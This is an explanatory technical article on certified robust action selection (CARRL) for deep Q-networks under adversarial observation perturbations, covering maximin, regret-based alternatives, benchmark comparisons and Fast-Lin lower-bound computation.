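# Certified robust action selection in deep Q-networks

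## Deep Q-networks and false observations

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that scores the actions open to an agent, such as a program playing a video game or a controller steering a robot. Each score estimates, from an observation of the agent's surroundings, how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now. Normally the agent takes the action with the highest score. When the observation may be wrong by a limited amount, certified robust action selection instead computes a guaranteed minimum for each action's score and chooses the action with the highest minimum. Björn Lütjens, Michael Everett and Jonathan How of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented this rule in 2019 as CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL). *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) added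 further guarantees and tests.

### Rewards, Q-values and the greedy action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions lead to reward. At each time step the world is in some state $s$. In Pong, the state is the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles. The agent takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $r$, which may be zero for long stretches. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) uses the change in the game score as the reward and notes that feedback on an action may come thousands of steps later. An agent that considered only the next reward would play badly, so the agent needs to forecast all future reward.

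In that forecast, later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes that action in state $s$ and acts well from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; \text{state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ at } t=0\right].$$

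An agent that knew these numbers exactly could act well without planning ahead, because they already take the future into account.

A table could hold one Q-value for every state and action in a very small problem, but screens full of pixels allow far too many states, so Mnih and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the Q-values. Its input was the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and it had one output for each available action, with 4 to 18 actions depending on the game. Training relies on the condition that an action's Q-value should equal the reward it brings plus $\gamma$ times the best Q-value in the next state. The training algorithm draws past moves from a memory, compares the two sides of this equation, and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference. The resulting agents beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari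 games and a human expert on three.

Everett and colleagues use "Q-value" for the network's estimate of expected reward, not the true expected reward, and this distinction affects what a guarantee about Q-values can establish. The greedy action is the one with the highest Q-value for the observation the agent receives, $\operatorname{argmax}_a Q(s,a)$. During training, a DQN agent also takes some random actions to explore. After training, it normally takes the greedy action every time.

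### How an observation can be false

The Atari agents saw only the screen, not the internal state of the machine that ran the game, so their observations were incomplete, but they were correct. An observation perturbation instead gives the agent numbers that do not match the true state, while leaving that state unchanged. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) lists sensor noise, imperfect state estimates and adversarial attacks among the causes. For example, a range finder may be off by 20 centimetres, someone may tamper with a position message sent between two machines, or an attacker may alter the pixels of a camera image before they reach the network.

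Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are wrong, a route that would be safe from the reported position can run into a wall from the real one. In the formal model in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), the next state depends only on the true state and the action taken. A false observation therefore does harm at a given step only if it leads the agent to take a different action from the one it would have taken on seeing the true state.

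So everything hangs on how easily the greedy action flips. Suppose the two best actions have Q-values of 5.0 and 4.8. The choice changes once a perturbation shifts the gap between them by more than 0.2. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, explain why very small changes can do this: deep networks often learn functions made up of large linear pieces, so near a given observation the output behaves much like a weighted sum of the inputs. If the gap has weight $w_i$ on input $i$, and the attacker may move every input by at most $\epsilon$, the attacker can shrink the gap by

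$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

by moving each input in the harmful direction. Every term is tiny, but there are many of them. The Atari network has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs. If the weights average 0.01 in size, a change of 0.001 per input moves the gap by about 0.28, and the greedy action flips. Random noise of the same size does much less, since most of its contributions cancel.

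An attacker does not have this leverage over a controller with four or five inputs, but the controller's greedy action can still change when the true state is close to a boundary between two actions. For example, a robot should swerve right if a pedestrian stands slightly to the left of its path, and left if the pedestrian stands slightly to the right, so an error of a few centimetres can reverse the choice. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) maps such boundaries for a game-playing network that chooses actions directly from images, without Q-values. It shifts an image step by step and colours each point by the action the network most often gives there. Small shifts could change the action drastically, so the weakness is not limited to DQNs.

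### The first attacks on DQNs

In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir reported in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that small changes to the input could mislead a DQN trained on Pong. They also proposed using such changes to steer what the network learns during training. Their attacker could change the game's pixels but not its score. It did not know the network's design, so it trained a replica and used that to compute the changes. For machines in the physical world, they suggested that an attacker might rearrange objects or light up certain areas with a laser pointer.

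A few weeks later Huang and colleagues attacked finished networks. They trained agents on four Atari games with DQN and with two other learning algorithms, TRPO and A3C, which train a network to give action probabilities directly. Their main tool was the fast gradient sign method. The attacker takes a loss $J$ that grows as the network's output moves away from the action it currently favours, computes the gradient of $J$ with respect to the observation $x$, and replaces the observation by

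$$x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

The attack moves every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$, in whichever direction does more harm under the linear approximation. A DQN's greedy choice stays constant under almost all tiny changes and therefore has a gradient of zero, so the attack on a DQN first turns the Q-values into probabilities.

In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more. Neighbouring shades in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so rounding to that format removes the change. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers after the camera has produced them, and could not get the same effect by painting a road. Larger changes to a few pixels also worked, and in one Pong example the most effective one added a fake ball below the real one. All three kinds of agent were vulnerable, the DQNs more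 than the others. Attacks computed on a different network lowered scores less, but the drop was still significant for most games.

The weakness persists in newer networks. In their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) count changes to observations among the most thoroughly studied attacks. They also describe attacks that keep much of their effect when transferred from a DQN to agents trained by other methods. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) say researchers are interested in guarantees because, after someone proposes an ordinary defence that works in tests, others design an attack against it.

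### The perturbation ball

No guarantee is possible against an attacker who can show the agent anything at all, because the observation would then carry no information. Work on the problem therefore assumes a limit. The simplest one lets each component of the observation be wrong by at most $\epsilon$. In symbols, with $s_0$ for the true state and $s_{\text{adv}}$ for what the agent receives,

$$\|s_{\text{adv}} - s_0\|_\infty = \max_i |s_{\text{adv},i} - s_{0,i}| \le \epsilon .$$

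The expression on the left is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest error in any single component. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) calls this limit the standard assumption. The set of all states within the limit is called the perturbation ball, although it is a square with two components and a cube with three. All components may be wrong by the full $\epsilon$ at once.

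Other norms make the components share an allowance. For any $p \ge 1$ the $\ell_p$ norm of a vector $x$ is

$$\|x\|_p = \left(|x_1|^p + \dots + |x_n|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$, the $\ell_p$ distance is ordinary distance, and the ball is round. With $p = 1$, it is the sum of the absolute errors, and the ball in two dimensions is a diamond, so an attacker who changes one component by the full $\epsilon$ cannot change the others. At equal $\epsilon$, the diamond fits inside the circle, which fits inside the square for $p = \infty$.

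Comparisons between norms need care for this reason. Huang and colleagues found $\ell_1$ attacks the most damaging, but they had scaled the limits to match the total change that an $\ell_\infty$ attack makes, so an $\ell_1$ attack could change $n$ inputs by a total of $\epsilon n$. An $\ell_1$ ball of that size contains the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball and much more, so the $\ell_1$ attacker had a wider choice of perturbations.

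A single $\epsilon$ makes sense for an image, where all pixels share one scale. It makes little sense for a robot whose observation consists of a position in metres, an angle in radians and a speed in metres per second. Setting $\epsilon = 0.1$ would allow an error of 10 centimetres, of nearly 6 degrees and of 0.1 metres per second, and nothing ties these three to each other or to the accuracy of the sensors. Give the position in centimetres instead, and the same $\epsilon$ allows an error of one millimetre. Some components, such as the robot's own goal, may be known exactly. Everett and colleagues therefore give each component its own limit $\epsilon_i$ and define the ball by dividing each error by its limit before taking the norm:

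$$\mathcal{B}_p(s_0, \epsilon) = \left\{ s : \left\| \left( \tfrac{s_1 - s_{0,1}}{\epsilon_1}, \dots, \tfrac{s_n - s_{0,n}}{\epsilon_n} \right) \right\|_p \le 1 \right\}.$$

A component whose limit is zero cannot change. When $p = \infty$, each component only has to stay within its own limit, so the ball is a box with sides of different lengths. The limit applies separately to each observation. Li and colleagues instead limit the combined size of the perturbations over an episode, so a large error at one step leaves less of the limit for the other steps.

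The definition starts from the true state, which the agent does not know. The agent can turn it around. The error from $s_0$ to $s_{\text{adv}}$ is the same vector as the error from $s_{\text{adv}}$ to $s_0$ with its sign reversed, and a norm ignores the sign:

$$\|s_{\text{adv}} - s_0\| = \|s_0 - s_{\text{adv}}\|.$$

If the observation lies in the ball around the true state, the true state must lie in a ball of the same shape around the observation. For example, if a sensor errs by at most 0.2 metres and reads 3.0 metres, the true distance is between 2.8 and 3.2 metres. The argument still holds when errors are divided by fixed limits $\epsilon_i$, but it fails if the limits vary with the true state, as with a sensor whose error grows with distance. The agent must then find every state that could have produced the reading, and that set need not be a ball centred on the reading.

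### Attack size and robustness allowance

The agent needs a size for the ball of possible true states around its observation, and this size can differ from the size of the attack. The attack size $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is how far noise or an attacker can actually move the observation, which the designer may not know. The robustness allowance $\epsilon_{\text{rob}}$ is how far the agent assumes the observation may have moved, and the designer chooses it. Everett and colleagues set the two equal when they prove guarantees and vary the allowance in their experiments. If the allowance is smaller than the attack size in some component, the true state may lie outside the ball the agent considers. If it is larger, the agent guards against states that could not have produced the observation. With an allowance of zero, the agent trusts the observation completely and takes the greedy action.

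Sensor noise often has no hard limit, so some errors will exceed the allowance. For a sensor with normally distributed error, Everett and colleagues suggest an allowance of twice the standard deviation, which covers the true value with 95% confidence. Sensor data sheets routinely give the standard deviation. The 95% applies to a single component, and with four independent components, the chance that all four errors stay within their limits at a given step is about 83%.

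Two related problems require other methods. A change to the dynamics, such as extra friction or an external push, alters the effect of an action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such changes separately from attacks on the observation. A change to the executed action makes the machine do something other than what the agent chose, even if the agent's observation was correct.

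A false observation gives the agent a region that contains the true state, but no probabilities for the states within it. If the agent had a model of how the attacker chose each perturbation, it could compute those probabilities and maximise the expected reward, but an attacker has no reason to reveal this. Checking whether the greedy action is safe across the region can raise a warning, as it does for image classifiers, but the agent must still act at that step. It therefore needs a way to choose an action given one possibly false observation and a trained network.

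## The worst-case value of an action and the rule that maximises it

An agent that knows only that the true state lies somewhere in the ball around its observation can still work out how low each action's Q-value might be. The worst-case value of action $a$ is its smallest Q-value in the ball:

$$Q_L(s_{\text{adv}}, a) = \min_{s \in \mathcal{B}_p(s_{\text{adv}},\, \epsilon_{\text{rob}})} Q(s, a).$$

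If the allowance covers the actual error, the network's Q-value for $a$ in the true state cannot be lower than this. Everett and colleagues define the robust-optimal action as the one with the highest worst-case value:

$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_a \; Q_L(s_{\text{adv}}, a).$$

For each action, the agent finds the lowest value over the states in the ball, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Decision theorists call this rule maximin and usually credit it to the statistician Abraham Wald. It is attractive here mainly because it needs no probabilities for the states. Earlier observations might rule out some states in the ball, but the rule as stated uses only the latest observation.

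Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the rule by considering an attacker that knows the true state $s_0$ and expects the agent to act greedily. The attacker searches within its limit for an observation at which the greedy action is the one with the lowest Q-value in $s_0$. If one exists, an agent that trusts it takes the worst action available. The agent does not know $s_0$, but it minimises each action's Q-value over a set of states that includes $s_0$, so the Q-value of its chosen action in $s_0$ is at least that action's worst-case value.

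Finding the exact minimum for a real network usually takes too long for a robot, so CARRL compares certified lower bounds. Everett and colleagues also apply the rule to networks that output a preference (logit) for each action instead of a Q-value. The agent then takes the action with the highest worst-case preference, though a preference does not measure reward.

### A two-action example

A network with one input and two actions is small enough to solve by hand. Let $\text{ReLU}(s)$ equal $s$ when $s$ is positive and zero otherwise, and let

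$$Q(s,1) = 2 - 3\,\text{ReLU}(s), \qquad Q(s,2) = 1 + \text{ReLU}(s).$$

Action 1 is the better choice while $s$ is negative, but its value falls quickly once $s$ is positive. The value of action 2 never drops below 1. The agent observes $s = -0.5$, where action 1 has a Q-value of 2 and action 2 has a Q-value of 1, so the greedy choice is action 1.

With an allowance of $\epsilon$, the ball runs from $-0.5-\epsilon$ to $-0.5+\epsilon$. Up to $\epsilon = 0.5$ it contains no positive state, both Q-values are constant across it, and nothing changes. Beyond 0.5, the right-hand end of the ball is at $\epsilon - 0.5$, and action 1 has its lowest value there:

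$$Q_L(-0.5,\, 1) = 2 - 3(\epsilon - 0.5) = 3.5 - 3\epsilon.$$

Action 2's worst-case value stays at 1 because its Q-value only rises. The two worst-case values are equal at $\epsilon = 2.5/3 \approx 0.833$, and for any larger $\epsilon$ the robust-optimal action is 2.

At $\epsilon = 0.9$, the ball runs from −1.4 to 0.4, and the worst-case values of actions 1 and 2 are 0.8 and 1. If an attacker reports −0.5 when the true state is 0.4, the greedy agent takes action 1, worth 0.8 in the true state, while the robust agent takes action 2, worth 1.4. If the observation of −0.5 is correct, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth 1, so the robust agent gets 1 less than the greedy agent. The agent has to accept one of these risks without knowing whether the observation is correct.

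The two Q-values cross at $s = 0.25$, so when the true state is 0.4, an attacker needs only a reading below 0.25 to make a greedy agent take the wrong action. When the true state is −1.4, the wrong action is 2, and the attacker would need a reading above 0.25, which is 1.65 away and out of reach. The greedy choice at −0.5 is wrong only if the true state is above 0.25, which is the case for about 8% of the ball. Maximin does not account for how small this fraction is.

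### Robustness checks and larger obstacles

Researchers had certified neural networks before CARRL, mostly image classifiers. Applied to a DQN, their kind of check tests whether the greedy action $a_g$ stays greedy over the whole ball:

$$Q(s, a_g) \ge Q(s, a) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every } s \text{ in the ball.}$$

A robustness check returns "yes", "no" or "unsure" but does not change the decision. Everett and colleagues note that most papers on certified classifiers do not discuss what to do when the decision is fragile. A robot cannot set a doubtful case aside. Classifier errors also usually count as equally bad, whereas one wrong action may delay a robot by a second and another may cause a collision, a difference that Q-values express.

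In the example, the check succeeds up to an allowance of 0.75, where the ball reaches the crossing point, but the robust choice changes only at 0.833. At $\epsilon = 0.8$, action 1 is no longer best in every state, but its worst-case value of 1.1 is still higher than action 2's value of 1. A failed check therefore does not mean that the agent should change its action. If the check succeeds, the agent can keep the greedy action, because if action 1 is at least as good as action 2 in every state, its minimum is at least as high too.

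A simpler precaution for a robot among pedestrians is to treat each pedestrian as wider than they are. Lütjens and colleagues distinguish their rule from this because Q-values also contain information about how the other agent behaves, such as whether it cooperates. Two pedestrians with the same position error would get the same wider circle, even if one tends to step aside and the other walks straight on, but their worst-case values differ if the network has learned the difference. Worst-case values also still rank the actions when every path crosses the enlarged circle. Widening doesn't apply when the uncertain quantity is a speed or the angle of a pole, because neither has a radius to enlarge.

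### Other ways to choose from the same ball

At $\epsilon = 0.9$, maximin compares action 1's value of 0.8 with action 2's value of 1, but no single state gives both. The 0.8 belongs to state 0.4, where action 2 is worth 1.4. The 1 belongs to states at or below zero, where action 1 is worth 2. Minimax regret avoids this mismatch by comparing the actions state by state. The regret of an action in a state is its shortfall against the best action there, and the agent takes the action whose largest regret is smallest:

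$$\operatorname{argmin}_a \; \max_{s \in \mathcal{B}} \left[ \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) \right].$$

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) credits this kind of regret to Savage (1951). Action 1 has its largest regret, 0.6, in state 0.4. Action 2 has a regret of 1 wherever $s$ is zero or less. Minimax regret therefore selects action 1 and does not switch until the allowance reaches 1.0.

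Minimax regret has an advantage over maximin when one state in the ball is hopeless. Suppose a crash is unavoidable in one possible state, where the two actions are worth −10.0 and −10.1, and the second action is worth 5 more in every other state. Maximin chooses the first action because its worst case is 0.1 better. Minimax regret chooses the second because it counts the crash state only as a difference of 0.1, which is all the agent can influence there.

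There are objections to regret as well. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* argues that regret gives a decision's best case as much weight as its worst, and shows on a facility-location problem that the result can be severely optimistic. Regret also depends on which other actions are available. If the example gains a third action worth $-5 + 20\,\text{ReLU}(s)$, which is −5 at the observation and 3 in state 0.4, the largest regrets become 2.2 for action 1, 1.6 for action 2 and 7 for action 3. The agent then switches from action 1 to action 2, even though it does not take the added action. Under maximin, adding an action cannot change the order of the others, because each worst-case value depends on one action alone.

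A third possibility is to choose the action with the highest average Q-value over the ball. If every state in the ball is equally likely, action 1 has a mean Q-value of about 1.87 and action 2 of about 1.04. Averaging favours action 1 until the allowance reaches about 1.87, which matches action 1's mean only by coincidence. Averaging suits ordinary sensor noise, because an agent that makes thousands of decisions and has the right probabilities cannot get a higher expected Q-value by any other choice. But an attacker does not pick states at random. Suppose the true state is either −0.5, honestly reported, or 0.4, falsely reported. Action 2 then has the higher expected Q-value only if the agent puts the chance of an attack above 62.5%. Taking action 2 at a lower chance of attack gives up some expected Q-value to protect against the bad outcome, which may be sensible if that outcome is a collision.

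Everett and colleagues propose a variant that also penalises an action for the spread of its Q-values. With $Q_U$ for the highest Q-value in the ball and $\lambda \ge 0$ for the strength of the penalty, their reduced-sensitivity rule selects

$$\operatorname{argmax}_a \; \left[ Q_L(s_{\text{adv}},a) - \lambda\,\big(Q_U(s_{\text{adv}},a) - Q_L(s_{\text{adv}},a)\big) \right].$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is maximin. As $\lambda$ grows, the agent comes to prefer whichever action is least sensitive to the input, whatever its value. In the example, the spreads are 1.2 and 0.4, so the penalty adds to action 2's lead. The rule suits a designer who wants a predictable outcome and will give up some reward to get it. However, the score equals $(1+\lambda)Q_L - \lambda Q_U$, so a better best case lowers an action's score. With $\lambda = 1$ and an allowance of 0.72, action 1 is worth at least 1.34 throughout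 the ball and action 2 at most 1.22, yet their scores are 0.68 and 0.78, so the agent takes action 2, which is worse in every possible state. In this example, this can happen for any $\lambda$ above 0.5. It cannot happen with maximin, minimax regret or the average.

| Criterion at $\epsilon = 0.9$ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Choice | Allowance at which the choice switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (Q-value at the observation) | 2 | 1 | 1 | never |
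| Maximin (worst-case value) | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 0.833 |
| Minimax regret (largest regret, lower is better) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Uniform average | 1.87 | 1.04 | 1 | 1.87 |
| Reduced sensitivity, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 |

An agent can do better than any row of this table by randomising its choice of action. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which studies treatment choice when some causes are missing from the data, finds that minimax regret leads to randomising when neither option is better throughout. Here, taking action 1 with probability 5/8 cuts the largest expected regret to 0.375. Randomising can also improve the worst-case expected value. If the agent takes action 1 a quarter of the time and action 2 otherwise, its expected Q-value is 1.25 in every state of the ball, compared with the guaranteed 1 from action 2 alone. But the 1.25 is only an average,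 and it assumes that the attacker cannot predict the draw. CARRL always takes a single action, so its guarantee is lower but holds every time.

### Defences trained on regret

In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues object that maximin can be extremely conservative. They also criticise training methods that try to keep the agent's action the same across similar observations, because an attack that gets through can still do great damage. They illustrate this on a simulated highway with an attacker that chooses when to attack. All the agents score about 22 without attack. Only 5% of the attempted attacks changed the action of an agent trained with RADIAL, one of the methods they criticise, but its score fell to 4.16. One of their own agents still scored 20.1 even though attacks changed its action 60% of the time. The sample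 was small, with six to eight attempted attacks per method, but it shows why counting changed actions is a poor measure of safety.

Their "regret" is not Savage's. It is the value a policy would have if its observations were correct, minus the value of the same policy under attack, so there is no comparison with the best available action. Minimising even this over all attackers is impractical. There are infinitely many attackers to consider, and the objective does not break down into one-step problems as Q-learning requires. Belaire and colleagues therefore add up a simpler quantity at each step, the amount by which the immediate reward $R$ could fall short of what the observation promises:

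$$R(s_{\text{adv}}, a) - \min_{s \in \mathcal{B}} R(s, a).$$

Cumulative Contradictory Expected Regret is the expected discounted sum of the agent's regret at each step. RAD-DRN, one of the methods that minimise it, trains a network to predict this sum for each action, much as a DQN predicts cumulative reward, and takes the action with the lowest predicted sum.

If Q-values replace rewards in the two-action example, the shortfall at $\epsilon = 0.9$ is 1.2 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The method would take action 2, while minimax regret selects action 1. It would take action 2 even at an allowance of 0.6, where action 1 is worth at least 1.7 and action 2 at most 1.1. A low shortfall means only that an action's value is steady, so the criterion resembles the reduced-sensitivity rule with a heavy penalty. Belaire and colleagues recognise that RAD-DRN can lose reward when nobody attacks,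 so they add a network that chooses between the reward-maximising action and the action with the lowest predicted regret.

The experiments tested the agents on driving simulations and Atari games, using two attacks. The first is a separate learning agent, trained against each defence in turn, that picks false observations to lower the defender's total reward. The second, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small gradient steps within the perturbation limit. Each cell below gives the mean score without attack, then under the learned attacker, then under PGD.

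| Task | DQN | CARRL | RAD-DRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 24.9 / 3.7 / 15.7 | 24.4 / 4.9 / 12.4 | 24.9 / 22.7 / 18.8 |
| Roundabout | 9.6 / 9.0 / 9.0 | 9.8 / 9.8 / 5.9 | 10.4 / 9.3 / 9.2 |
| Pong | 21 / −21 / −21 | 13 / 11 / 6 | 21 / 14 / 14 |
| Bank Heist | 1325 / 0 / 0.4 | 849 / 830 / 790 | 1340 / 1170 / 1211 |

In Bank Heist, maximin makes CARRL robust but lowers its score. Attacks reduce that score by at most 7%, while the undefended DQN loses its entire score, but CARRL starts so low that RAD-DRN scores higher under attack than CARRL does without one. On the highway, CARRL does well without an attack, but it does only slightly better than the DQN under the learned attacker and worse than the DQN under PGD. On the roundabout, CARRL scores highest under the learned attacker, although Belaire and colleagues, who report these figures, write that their methods beat all other robust approaches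 in every driving task. RAD-DRN also trails other defences in Pong, which Belaire and colleagues attribute to sparse and mostly similar rewards that leave it few differences to learn from.

The attacks in these tests were weaker than an attack at every step, because the attacker could act only at every second step in the driving tasks and every fifth step in the Atari games. RAD-DRN also estimates the minimum reward from ten states sampled from the ball, so it is not guaranteed to find the lowest. It needs new training, whereas CARRL works on an already trained DQN.

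Belaire and two co-authors later moved from the worst case towards the average in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*. The agent forms a belief by assigning probabilities to the states near its observation, then subtracts a multiple of the expected loss under that belief from each action's Q-value. The simpler of the paper's two methods for forming the belief gives more weight to states in which the agent would have acted differently, since an attacker has most to gain by hiding those. In the two-action example, if a standard softmax converts Q-values into probabilities, state 0.4 gets about 1.36 times the weight of state −0.5. An average with these weights would still favour action 1.

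The second way, A3B, also considers what else the attacker could have done. If the attacker could have shown the agent a much more harmful false observation from some state, that state is a less likely explanation of what the agent sees. A3B scored 21 in Pong without attack and at least 20.8 under the two attacks in the main tests. In Road Runner, another Atari game, it scored 44,290 without attack and at least 41,001 under attack. CARRL scored 26,510 without attack and at least 22,100 under attack in the same game.

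However, the scores for CARRL and A3B may not be comparable. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* describes different attacks from those Belaire and colleagues used in 2023, including a PGD attack with a limit of 0.1, where the earlier work used 3/255 or 5/255 (about 0.01 to 0.02). Yet both papers report exactly the same scores for CARRL. If the later paper reused the earlier scores, CARRL and A3B did not face the same attacks.

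## Computing a guaranteed lower bound on a Q-value

CARRL compares how low each action's Q-value could fall within the ball, which is hard to compute exactly for a ReLU network. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs and is on when the sum is positive. Once the on-off state of every unit is fixed, the Q-value is a linear function of the observation, and its minimum is easy to find. The difficulty comes from the number of on-off patterns. Twenty units that can switch within the ball allow up to $2^{20}$ patterns, about a million. The network that Everett and colleagues trained for collision avoidance has two layers of 64 units, which allow up to $2^{128}$ patterns, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

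Many of these patterns occur nowhere in the ball, and an exact solver can discard them in groups, but every known exact method still takes exponential time in the worst case. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that checking the robustness of a ReLU network is NP-complete. An algorithm that was fast on every network would therefore also give a fast way to solve many scheduling, routing and packing problems that have no known fast algorithm. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee to estimate the smallest decision-changing $\ell_1$ perturbation to within a factor of about $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of units. In practice, the exact solver Reluplex can take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden units.

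Exact minimisation takes little computation when the perturbation ball contains only a few states. In their Pong test, Everett and colleagues let the attacker move the ball on the screen by a whole number of pixels, so they could run the network on every possible position and take the lowest Q-value. This isn't possible for sensor readings in metres or radians, because the perturbation ball then contains infinitely many states. Sampling some of them is quick but can miss the lowest Q-value.

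A robot needs any error in its value estimates to be in the safe direction. A certified lower bound $Q_l$ ensures this because it never exceeds the worst-case value $Q_L$. If the bound is loose, it understates the action's worst-case value, but the guarantee still holds. A loose bound can still change the agent's choice, because the agent compares the actions' bounds. If every bound were 0.3 too low, the actions would stay in the same order, but if one action's bound is looser than another's, the agent may pick the wrong action.

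### Enclosing one hidden unit

CARRL adapts Fast-Lin, a method that Weng and colleagues developed for image classifiers. The method works layer by layer, bounding the values each unit can take over the ball. For each hidden unit, let $z$ be the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and let $l$ and $u$ be numbers such that $l \le z \le u$ for every state in the ball.

In the first layer, these limits follow directly from the weights. Suppose a unit computes $z = 2s_1 - s_2 - 0.6$, the observation is $(1, 1)$, and its two components may be wrong by up to 0.1 and 0.3. At the observation, $z$ is 0.4. The first error can change it by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.3, so $z$ lies between −0.1 and 0.9.

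A unit with $l \ge 0$ is active. Its output equals $z$ throughout the ball. A unit with $u \le 0$ is inactive and always outputs zero. Both are linear, so Fast-Lin treats them exactly. The unit in the example is undecided, because its input can be negative or positive. Its graph has a bend at zero, and Fast-Lin encloses the graph between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

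The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. It is the tightest linear upper bound, since any line above the graph must be at least this high at both ends. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. It is a valid lower bound, but it is below zero for negative $z$, where a ReLU outputs zero. The vertical distance between the lines is $-ul/(u-l)$ everywhere. For $l = -1.5$ and $u = 0.5$, the slope is 0.25 and the distance is 0.375, so at $z = -1.5$ the lower line is 0.375 below the ReLU's output.

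### One linear function per action

The output layer computes a Q-value as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound this sum from below, Fast-Lin replaces each undecided unit with its lower line if its weight is positive, and with its upper line if its weight is negative, because a higher output then lowers the Q-value. This gives a lower bound that is linear in the last hidden layer's inputs. Those inputs are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so Fast-Lin repeats the replacement layer by layer until the bound depends only on the observation. In earlier layers, the choice of line depends on the sign of the combined weight, which includes the effect of all later layers.

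In symbols, take a network with $m$ layers, weight matrices $W^{(k)}$ and bias vectors $b^{(k)}$, whose last layer outputs one Q-value per action. For each hidden layer $k$, let $D^{(k)}$ be a diagonal matrix with one entry per unit: 1 if the unit is active, 0 if it is inactive and $u/(u-l)$ if it is undecided. With $D^{(0)}$ as the identity matrix, the combined weights are

$$A^{(m-1)} = W^{(m)} D^{(m-1)}, \qquad A^{(k-1)} = A^{(k)} W^{(k)} D^{(k-1)}.$$

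The entry $A^{(k)}_{j,r}$ is the weight that the input of unit $r$ in layer $k$ has in the bound for action $a_j$. An undecided unit with a negative combined weight needs the upper line, which differs from the lower one by the shift $l$. The matrix $H^{(k)}$ records these shifts. Its entry $H^{(k)}_{r,j}$ is $l^{(k)}_r$ if unit $r$ is undecided and $A^{(k)}_{j,r}$ is negative, and zero otherwise. Then for every state $s$ in the ball,

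$$Q(s, a_j) \;\ge\; A^{(0)}_{j,:}\, s + \Gamma_j, \qquad \Gamma_j = b^{(m)}_j + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} A^{(k)}_{j,:}\left(b^{(k)} - H^{(k)}_{:,j}\right).$$

The row $A^{(0)}_{j,:}$ has one coefficient for each component of the observation, and $\Gamma_j$ collects everything that does not depend on the state.

This calculation requires $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit. Weng and colleagues compute them layer by layer with the same method. The first layer is linear in the observation, so its limits can be computed directly. They then treat the second layer as the output of a shorter network, bound each of its units from below and above, and use these limits to sort the units into active, inactive and undecided. They repeat this for each later hidden layer. Loose limits in an early layer widen the limits in later ones and can leave more units undecided there.

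In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same procedure from the dual of a linear program. Weng and colleagues call the match a coincidence and say they made the two lines parallel to save computation.

### The minimum over the ball

A linear function over a ball has a minimum that a single formula gives. Write each state as $s = s_{\text{adv}} + \epsilon_{\text{rob}} \circ y$, where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors component by component and $y$ is a vector with $\|y\|_p \le 1$. The fixed part of the bound is its value at the observation, and the variable part is $(\epsilon_{\text{rob}} \circ A^{(0)}_{j,:})\,y$. The lowest value that the variable part can take is minus the dual norm of the vector in brackets, so

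$$Q_l(s_{\text{adv}}, a_j) = -\left\|\epsilon_{\text{rob}} \circ A^{(0)}_{j,:}\right\|_q + A^{(0)}_{j,:}\, s_{\text{adv}} + \Gamma_j, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

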